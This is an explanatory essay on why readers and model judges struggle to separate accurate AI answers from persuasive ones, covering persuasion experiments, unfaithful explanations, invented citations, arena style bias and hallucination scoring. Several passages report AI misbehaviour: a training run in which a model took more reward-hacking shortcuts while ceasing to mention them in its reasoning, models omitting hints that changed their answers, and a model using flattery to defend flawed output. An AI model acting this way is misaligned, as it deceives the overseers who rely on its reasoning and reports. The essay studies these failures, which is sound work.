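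This test changed message length, waiting time and the number of claims together, so it can't show which mattered. Two other results suggest that the number of claims did. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well their partner understood them or how much they enjoyed the conversation. When the researchers analyzed the number of claims and the number of words together, the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words.

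### Did the listeners notice?

Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion across 13 conditions, such as laypeople, coached debaters and individual models. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% (R² = 0.75). If people discounted the false claims they heard, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

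With only 13 conditions, a few unusual models could account for part of the difference between those two figures. The conditions also differed in many ways besides their claims, so a correlation across conditions can't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. But the result agrees with the first study, in which false claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones.

After each conversation, participants also rated how much their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

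The question about lying is an imperfect test of whether participants noticed errors. A participant who noticed errors might have thought her partner was honest but mistaken, and so given a low rating. Still, someone who recognised several false statistics in 15 minutes would surely suspect that her partner had made some of them up. The very low correlation suggests that this seldom happened.

Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A listener who preferred human arguments to machine ones would therefore not have avoided inaccurate claims.

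### How much does this matter outside an experiment?

Most of the effect had worn off by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, when the researchers asked participants to rate the same issues again. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would add up to a larger lasting change.

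The researchers also paid people to take part, and the persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much attention unpaid. The debaters were strangers who could only type, so a friend or a doorstep canvasser might do better against a model than they did.

But the effects extended beyond ratings. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a model gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. When the researchers offered participants another bonus about four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more because of the earlier conversation.

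Earlier comparisons between models and people had mixed results. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The models were more persuasive by only 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone who had heard from a model would be more persuaded than someone who had heard from a person about 50.6% of the time.

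This doesn't contradict the 2025 experiments, which mainly compared persuasion by models against no persuasion. It is harder to reconcile with the models' win over the debaters, but the studies tested different things. The meta-analysis covers research up to May 2025, with models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas the debaters faced some newer models that were instructed to use facts. Seven of the twelve comparisons in the meta-analysis also used a single written message, which people can take their time writing, so a model gains little from being fast.

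That explanation is attractive but unproven. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference between single messages and conversations in how well models did compared with people. Models did relatively better in conversations only in an analysis that also accounted for the model and the subject, and the researchers acknowledge that twelve results are too few for such a complicated analysis. The results also varied widely from study to study, so the average of 0.02 is a poor guide to any particular model or setting.

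### How well do readers spot wrong answers?

The people in the political experiments were not trying to find errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now outdated.

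One way to score these estimates is to measure how often participants trusted a randomly chosen right answer more than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 59% or 60%, depending on the model, while the probabilities the models gave to their own answers scored 75% to 78%. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations did not convey it to readers.

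Participants also overestimated the accuracy of the answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the two models that answered multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only about half the time. Participants who had found chatbots more reliable in daily life would understandably have trusted the answers too much. But this can't explain why participants were so poor at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

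Participants' doubts didn't help much either. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had no good basis for trusting or doubting the model.

Participants had much less confidence in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence. By default, however, a model's wording is not always a good guide to its accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that about 15% of the answers GPT-4o worded with strong certainty were wrong. Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whether they sounded sure or not.

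Readers have similar trouble with practical advice. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, people mostly agreed with the accurate answers. They were sceptical of some inaccurate answers but accepted others. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) compared how experts and ordinary users judged advice for people whose abusers use technology against them, for example to track them. Users felt no more confident about following the answers that experts rated as perfect than the flawed ones. The experts rated few answers as perfect, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

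### Do experts do better?

Experts can judge an answer better because they have more knowledge to compare it with. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

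In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these cases (65%), so they were not following the assistant blindly, but they switched to a wrong answer in the other 17 (35%).

The doctors made the opposite mistake more often. They were wrong and the assistant was right in 171 cases, and in 61 of those they did not correct themselves. The study's figures imply that the assistant alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher on average by always accepting its answer. That could still be a bad policy in a clinic, because some errors are much more dangerous than others and a different assistant might be less accurate. But more suspicion would not necessarily have improved the doctors' results, because they needed to doubt the assistant's wrong answers without rejecting its correct ones.

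Even experts can judge badly when they have learned to trust a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were categories attached to images, so fluent or persuasive writing can't explain the drop.

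Good writing can give even experts a false first impression. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which included writing a legal judgment. At first, even the expert jury thought the judgments were formally correct and well written. But the models had cited statutes that don't exist and applied real ones to irrelevant points, and all of them scored zero for their use of legal provisions. The jury caught these errors because marking the exam required it to check the law as well as the prose.

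Some errors are easy for the right person to catch. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a test in which a model drafted hospital discharge notes for six doctors to edit. In 50 drafts, the researchers found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. A single error is weak evidence, but this one concerned a simple fact about a particular patient, which a doctor could check against the record of the visit.

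### Confidence and checking

Most of the people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) believed that they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. Their greater confidence on familiar subjects is sensible, given how much knowledge helped the doctors. But one participant looked for "a weird way to say it", which would do little to reveal an error in a well-written answer. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that fluent language strongly influences people's judgments of a model's answers and can hide factual errors.

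Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* and found high awareness of AI mistakes. Many respondents said they checked answers, for example against other online sources. This is encouraging, since comparing sources is a much better test than rereading the answer. However, people may remember the times they checked more easily than the many times they didn't.

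In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) observed what people did instead of asking them. They gave participants puzzles with tempting wrong answers, like those in the faint-font experiment. Some participants worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

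In the first experiment, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted it 80% of the time. That figure somewhat exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm.

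The chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. Its users rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone. But about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so its users solved only about 51% of the puzzles, roughly 5 percentage points more than people without it. Their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy. Confidence also didn't fall significantly among users who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

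In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had got it right. These people rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in a group that had neither payment nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, 92% instead of 88%, so they had become better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback is harder to get outside a laboratory, where someone who repeats a chatbot's false statistic in a speech may never find out that it was wrong.

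## Do explanations and citations make an answer more trustworthy?

A reader who can't tell whether a language model's answer is right can ask for its reasons or its sources. The model will supply them in seconds, but it can do so for a wrong answer too. Researchers therefore distinguish plausible explanations, which convince the reader, from faithful ones, which report how the model actually reached its answer.

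In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers looked inside one of its Claude models as it added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

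The explanation is plausible and its arithmetic is correct, but it isn't faithful, because Claude didn't use the method it described. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to check that 36 + 59 is 95, since they can follow the carrying themselves. But a reader can learn little from the explanation about how far to trust Claude with longer sums.

Claude's explanations were faithful in some cases but not in others. When it needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it working out the square root of 64, as it said. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. Their method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, so a missing trace doesn't prove that there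 was no calculation. The backward reasoning is stronger evidence of an unfaithful explanation, because the researchers could see it happening.

### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers who study language processing drew this distinction before chatbots were common. Many explanations at the time were heat maps highlighting the words that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. Herman (2017) separated descriptive explanations from persuasive ones in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined "plausible" and "faithful" as they are used here, drawing on Herman and on a 2019 paper by Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter.

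They thought an explanation that was plausible but unfaithful might be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that an offender will commit another crime. Suppose the explanation cites the offender's past convictions, but the model relied on his postcode. The judge might well object to the use of the postcode, but will never learn that the model used it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't measure faithfulness by rating explanations. People need explanations because they don't know how the model works, so they can judge only whether an explanation sounds right. An explanation can also help people without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when its answer is right, and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although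 the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

### Reasons for and against the same answer

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how much a model's reasons sway people on common-sense questions. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. Using only facts readers already knew, GPT-4o argued both that a bedroom was plausible because it is private and quiet, and that it was implausible because many people share theirs.

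The researchers used 100 questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense. For each question, they took the expected answer and one of the wrong options, and had GPT-4o write reasons for and against each. People then rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the reasons for it, the reasons against it, or both. The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with earlier ratings of the same answers, given without any reasons. The table shows the average change.

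| Reasons shown | Social, expected answer | Social, wrong answer | General, expected answer | General, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

Giving reasons in favour of an answer made the wrong answers seem more plausible but the expected ones less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers take this to mean it is only plausible. Dahlman's "eligible" has an upper limit for much the same reason.

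The ratings without reasons came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters could account for some of these changes. Among the new ratings, though, wrong answers averaged about 2.8 with reasons in favour and 1.9 with reasons against.

Reasons of every kind also narrowed the gap between the expected answer and the wrong one. The expected answer led by 1.8 points on the social questions and 1.9 on the general ones when no reasons were given, but by only 0.9 to 1.5 points when they were. GPT-4o's reasons therefore left people less sure of a distinction they had made well without help. This doesn't prove that anyone came to believe something false, because the expected answer to such a question is only the one that most people find most plausible.

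Palta and colleagues also collected 13,600 ratings from 17 language models. Reasons in favour of an answer raised the models' ratings by about 0.6 points on average, compared with 0.1 or less for people. The models' ratings rose for both expected and wrong answers. Reasons against an answer lowered the models' ratings by 0.8 to 1.3 points and people's by 0.8 to 0.9.

If a model can argue equally well for either side, its argument for one side is no evidence that this side is right, so the ratio in the odds formula is 1. Challenging the model may not help either. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which management consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model used flattery and other persuasion techniques to defend what it had written.

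### Did explanations improve people's decisions?

A persuasive explanation could still help people decide well if it persuaded them mainly when the answer was right. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Each participant read facts about 20 real individuals and judged either whether each student had passed a class or whether each adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, while the others also saw an explanation that the researchers had told GPT-4o to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

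Decisions were about equally accurate in all four groups (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected the persuasive explanations to reduce accuracy. People who read a neutral explanation followed the prediction more often than people who saw the prediction alone. An unplanned analysis suggested that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, and didn't make them follow the AI more than neutral explanations did. Among participants who saw no explanation or a neutral one, 31% scored higher than the AI, compared with 23% of those who read persuasive explanations, though that difference could be due to chance.

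One likely reason for these results is that GPT-4o's explanations drew on facts the participants could already see. An explanation might be that a student had never failed a class and studied for five to ten hours a week. Participants could easily confirm both facts, but that wasn't enough to determine whether the student had passed.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. They can use this text to reach the answer, so it seems more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards. But *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that the text can present a valid path to the solution that isn't the one the model took, and can leave out things that affected the answer.

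Researchers test for such omissions by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model then switches to C, its reasoning should mention the hint. In an early test of this kind, reported in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not show that an explanation is complete.

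*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Differences of a few percentage points between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but they may omit it simply because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

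Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that did this by accident. The run included a penalty meant to stop the model from taking shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

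Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

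This was a small run and not part of any released model. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Even after training that punishes admissions of shortcuts, a model's reasoning is still some evidence of whether it took one, though an admission is much better evidence than the lack of one. Suppose that a model takes shortcuts in 200 of 1,000 solutions, and its reasoning never mentions one it didn't take. At the start of training, the reasoning omits 22 of the 200 shortcuts, so 822 solutions mention no shortcut, and 2.7% of those contain one. By the end, it omits 73, and the share is 8.4%. That is still well below the 20% for all solutions,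 but it is three times as high as before, so the lack of an admission is weaker evidence that the model took no shortcut.

### Three questions about a citation

A citation directs the reader to a source outside the model. It supports a claim only if the source exists, contains what the answer attributes to it, and is correct. When Google's AI Overview repeated the April Fool's story about microscopic bees, the source met the first two conditions but not the third.

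Courts have dealt with many citations to sources that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of cases in which someone relied on material that an AI had invented, often earlier judgments. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025. The database includes only inventions that somebody noticed, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, checked the 4,841 papers accepted after peer review by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. In January 2026 it reported that 51 of them, or about 1%, contained invented references, at least 100 in total. An invented reference suggests that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up, though it doesn't mean that the paper's results are wrong.

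Invented quotations have also appeared in published work. Axios reports that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. A publication fired a reporter whose story about a rogue AI agent contained quotations that an AI had made up. Quotations are harder to check than court judgments because no index lists everything a person has said, so the surest check is often to ask the person.

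Search makes it easier for a model to cite real sources, but the sources may not support what it says. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang examined four search engines that wrote answers with citations. Only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported. The answers that people rated as more fluent and useful tended to have worse support. Those systems are now old, but the problem is still hard to notice, because a link to a respectable source looks the same whether or not the source supports the sentence.

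Most readers don't follow the links. The Pew Research Center studied the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits. This is understandable if the question was minor, such as when a shop closed, and Carneades would have approved. We can't tell from this figure how often people check when the question is important.

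A citation can increase trust even when nobody opens it. Yifan Ding and colleagues found in 2025 that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Some of them may have checked because they already had doubts, so reading the sources may not account for the whole difference.

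### When does an explanation help?

Suppose someone asks a model whether 8,051 is prime, and it says no, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. She can confirm this with one multiplication, whereas finding a factor herself by dividing by each prime in turn would take 23 divisions. The model might have reasoned, remembered or guessed, and its account of what it did might be unfaithful, but the multiplication still proves that 8,051 is not prime.

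Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help people who take advice from an AI only to the extent that they let people verify its answer, and that most explanations don't. Experiments published in 2023 by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues support this view. Participants solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes, because people could check the answer just as well without them.

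So an explanation helps when its steps are easier to check than the answer itself and are enough to establish that answer. The multiplication meets both conditions, whereas the facts about the student met only the first. A long mathematical proof may be too much work for a person to check, but a computer can check it if it is written in a language such as Lean.

A good citation can make an answer easy to check. If a model says that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy and cites a 90-page report, checking the claim could take an afternoon. If it also quotes the sentence it relies on and gives the page number, the reader can find the sentence in a minute and see whether the next sentence limits the claim to the first three months. The reader still has to decide whether the report is right, which depends partly on who wrote it and how they knew.

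## How can accuracy be measured separately from persuasiveness?

A judge who can't check an answer can only rate how it seems. If someone asks two language models how to descale a kettle and votes for the second reply, she may have noticed a mistake in the first or just liked the second one's tidy list of steps. Her vote is the same either way. Measuring accuracy requires evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing an answer is, such as an independent answer key. Some well-known rankings of language models use no such evidence.

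### What wins a vote

These rankings come from arenas, websites where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. They started from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method that gives each competitor a strength, β, and predicts each contest from the difference in strength. They then added differences in how the two replies were presented:

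log odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

Each Δ is how much more of some feature, such as bold text, A's reply has than B's. Each γ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning.

In an analysis of formatting alone, a reply with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% better odds of winning. Between evenly matched models, that would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. Adjusting for length and language as well reduced the 19% figure to 11%. A more varied vocabulary was associated with 17% better odds, and greater length with about 8% better odds.

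These effects are small on a single vote, but a model that formats heavily benefits across many contests. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, including gpt-oss-120b, which fell 48 places. Adjusting for formatting alone moved a version of Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the style-adjusted ranking with outside tests and found no evidence that it measured ability better than the unadjusted one. A long reply may win because it is more complete, and the adjustment then removes something voters were right to value. The researchers advise publishing both rankings so that readers can see how much a model's place depends on presentation. But both rankings still measure preference, and if voters can't tell a false reply from a true one in the same style, adjusting for style won't help.

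*RSI Arena* (2026) found a stronger pattern for length in a smaller set of votes. The longer answer won 72% of 999 contests. It won 57% when the two answers were almost the same length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. Across ten models, typical answer length correlated at 0.78 with the human rating, and at 0.72 after adjusting for style. The models that wrote more may also have been better, or the adjustment may have missed part of length's effect on voters, but we can't tell from the votes alone.

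### When the judge is a language model

Developers often replace human voters with a language model, which can compare thousands of replies overnight. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five model judges pairs of replies with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown, the codes for headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people who judged the same pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. The sample is small, but this preference can't reflect accuracy, because the content was identical.

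Model judges also respond to some of the cues that mislead people. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and model judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes research by Wu and Aji in which model judges chose eloquent answers over more accurate ones, then justified the choice by praising the style.

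*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes pairs of answers designed to expose such habits. In one pair, the correct answer is that nothing in particular happens to a phone left charging past 100%. The wrong answer, that the phone dies, includes a reference to a 2021 paper. A judge with no knowledge of batteries has good reason to prefer the answer with a reference, so an evaluator needs to know beforehand which answer is correct.

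Developers often defend model judges by pointing out that they agree with people. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people match one another. This is a good reason to use a model in place of human voters, but a judge that agrees with mistaken voters is mistaken too. In the ten-model comparison, *RSI Arena* found a correlation of 0.95 between human ratings and WildBench, a test in which a model judges chat answers, and 0.77 between human ratings and GPQA, a set of science questions with an answer key. With only ten models, the difference could be chance, but we would expect it if model judges share people's tastes.

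A judge can also look accurate because of the mix of cases in a test. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined models that compare two answers about a picture. The more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of the original cases, so a judge could have scored 68% by always picking it, without looking at the picture. The models scored a little over 65%. When the researchers raised the share of these misleading cases from 32% to 50%, the models' accuracy fell to just above chance.

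Not every model judge favors longer answers. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between an answer's length and the model judge's score was never above 0.15. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specially trained models, but the extra length didn't earn them higher scores. An evaluator therefore has to test each judge for length bias on the task at hand.

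### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

An answer key removes the need for a judge who might be swayed by a persuasive wrong answer, but most tests are scored in a way that rewards guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that under this rule abstaining is never the best choice, since even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

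"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Pretraining makes some errors hard to avoid, and these tests give developers a reason not to remove the guessing during post-training.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

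p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1, 75% means a penalty of 3, and 90% means a penalty of 9. (The paper prints the penalty for 75% as 2, but that would make it worth answering at anything above 67%.)

Consider two systems that take the same test of 100 questions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 65 |
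| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Abstained | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −20 | 50 |

A is more accurate, but the penalty for wrong answers takes 90 points from A and only 15 from B, which leaves A with a lower score than a system that answers nothing. If the two systems give the same answers except that A guesses where B abstains, then 5 of A's 30 guesses were right and 25 were wrong. B then scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a fifth of a point.

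This comparison would be unfair if nobody had told A about the penalty. A may have guessed, as students do, because most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions to state the target. Some national exams have done something similar, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. An evaluator can then repeat the test at several targets and see whether the system abstains more as the penalty rises.

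Kalai and colleagues also want penalties for wrong answers added to mainstream tests. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if developers still competed on nine others that reward guessing. The confidence target is hard to choose because the harm from a wrong answer depends on who is asking and why. Kalai and colleagues accept that any fixed value will be somewhat arbitrary, but argue that stating it makes the test fair to every model tested. A target also can't stop a model from giving a false answer in which it has high confidence.

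### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, runs a test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models couldn't search for answers. They were instructed to answer only if confident, and told that abstaining was better than being wrong. A second model then compared each answer with the answer key. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer cancels out one correct answer.

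The company also publishes a hallucination rate:

wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

The formula leaves out every question the model answered correctly. System A has a hallucination rate of 30 ÷ 30, or 100%, although 70% of its answers were right. System B's rate is 5 ÷ 35, or 14%. A system that got 99 questions right and the last one wrong would also have a rate of 100%. So the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, not how often its answers are wrong.

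In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

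The table combines these figures. Any number missing from the company's articles and leaderboard is calculated from the published ones. Because the published numbers are rounded, the results for a penalty of 9 could be off by almost ten points.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
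| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 is clearly the best of the four models if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. With a penalty of 3, it is roughly level with the two Gemini models, and with a penalty of 9, Argon is the best. The models were not told about the higher penalties and might have abstained more if they had been. Still, someone drafting pub quiz questions and someone looking up drug doses could reasonably choose different models based on these results.

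A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model that always abstains has a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that always abstaining also gives a net score of 0, which would have placed fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025. The best model then scored 4.8. Fable 5.2 has since scored 67 on a newer set of questions, which leaves out those that had become too easy.

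The company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, partly follows the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the index and a low hallucination rate another 5%. For a model that gets 60% of the questions right and 10% wrong, one more guess would raise its expected index score only if the guess had more than about a 65% chance of being right. Another part of the index, HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, is still scored only on correct answers.

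### What different checks establish

An answer key is one of several ways to check an output without relying on how it sounds. Each common method shows something different.

| Check | What it establishes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The answer matches the recorded one | The key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the model has memorised the test |
| Checking each claim | Each claim agrees with a source | The source is wrong, or true claims mislead by what they leave out |
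| Running code | The program works in the cases tested | The tests miss a fault or reject a correct program |
| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement differs from what people meant |

Answer keys need maintenance. Jackson and colleagues describe a draft question that asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Because several cases have addressed it, they changed the question to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020. When the company updated the test in October 2026, it again had to revise questions that were ambiguous or wrong.

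If a test is public, a model may have seen the answers in training. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or answers. For the new version of AA-Omniscience, it compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions. The average difference was 0.2 points. The company had only just released the public questions, so the comparison is mainly useful as a baseline. If models later do much better on the public questions, memorisation will be the likely reason.

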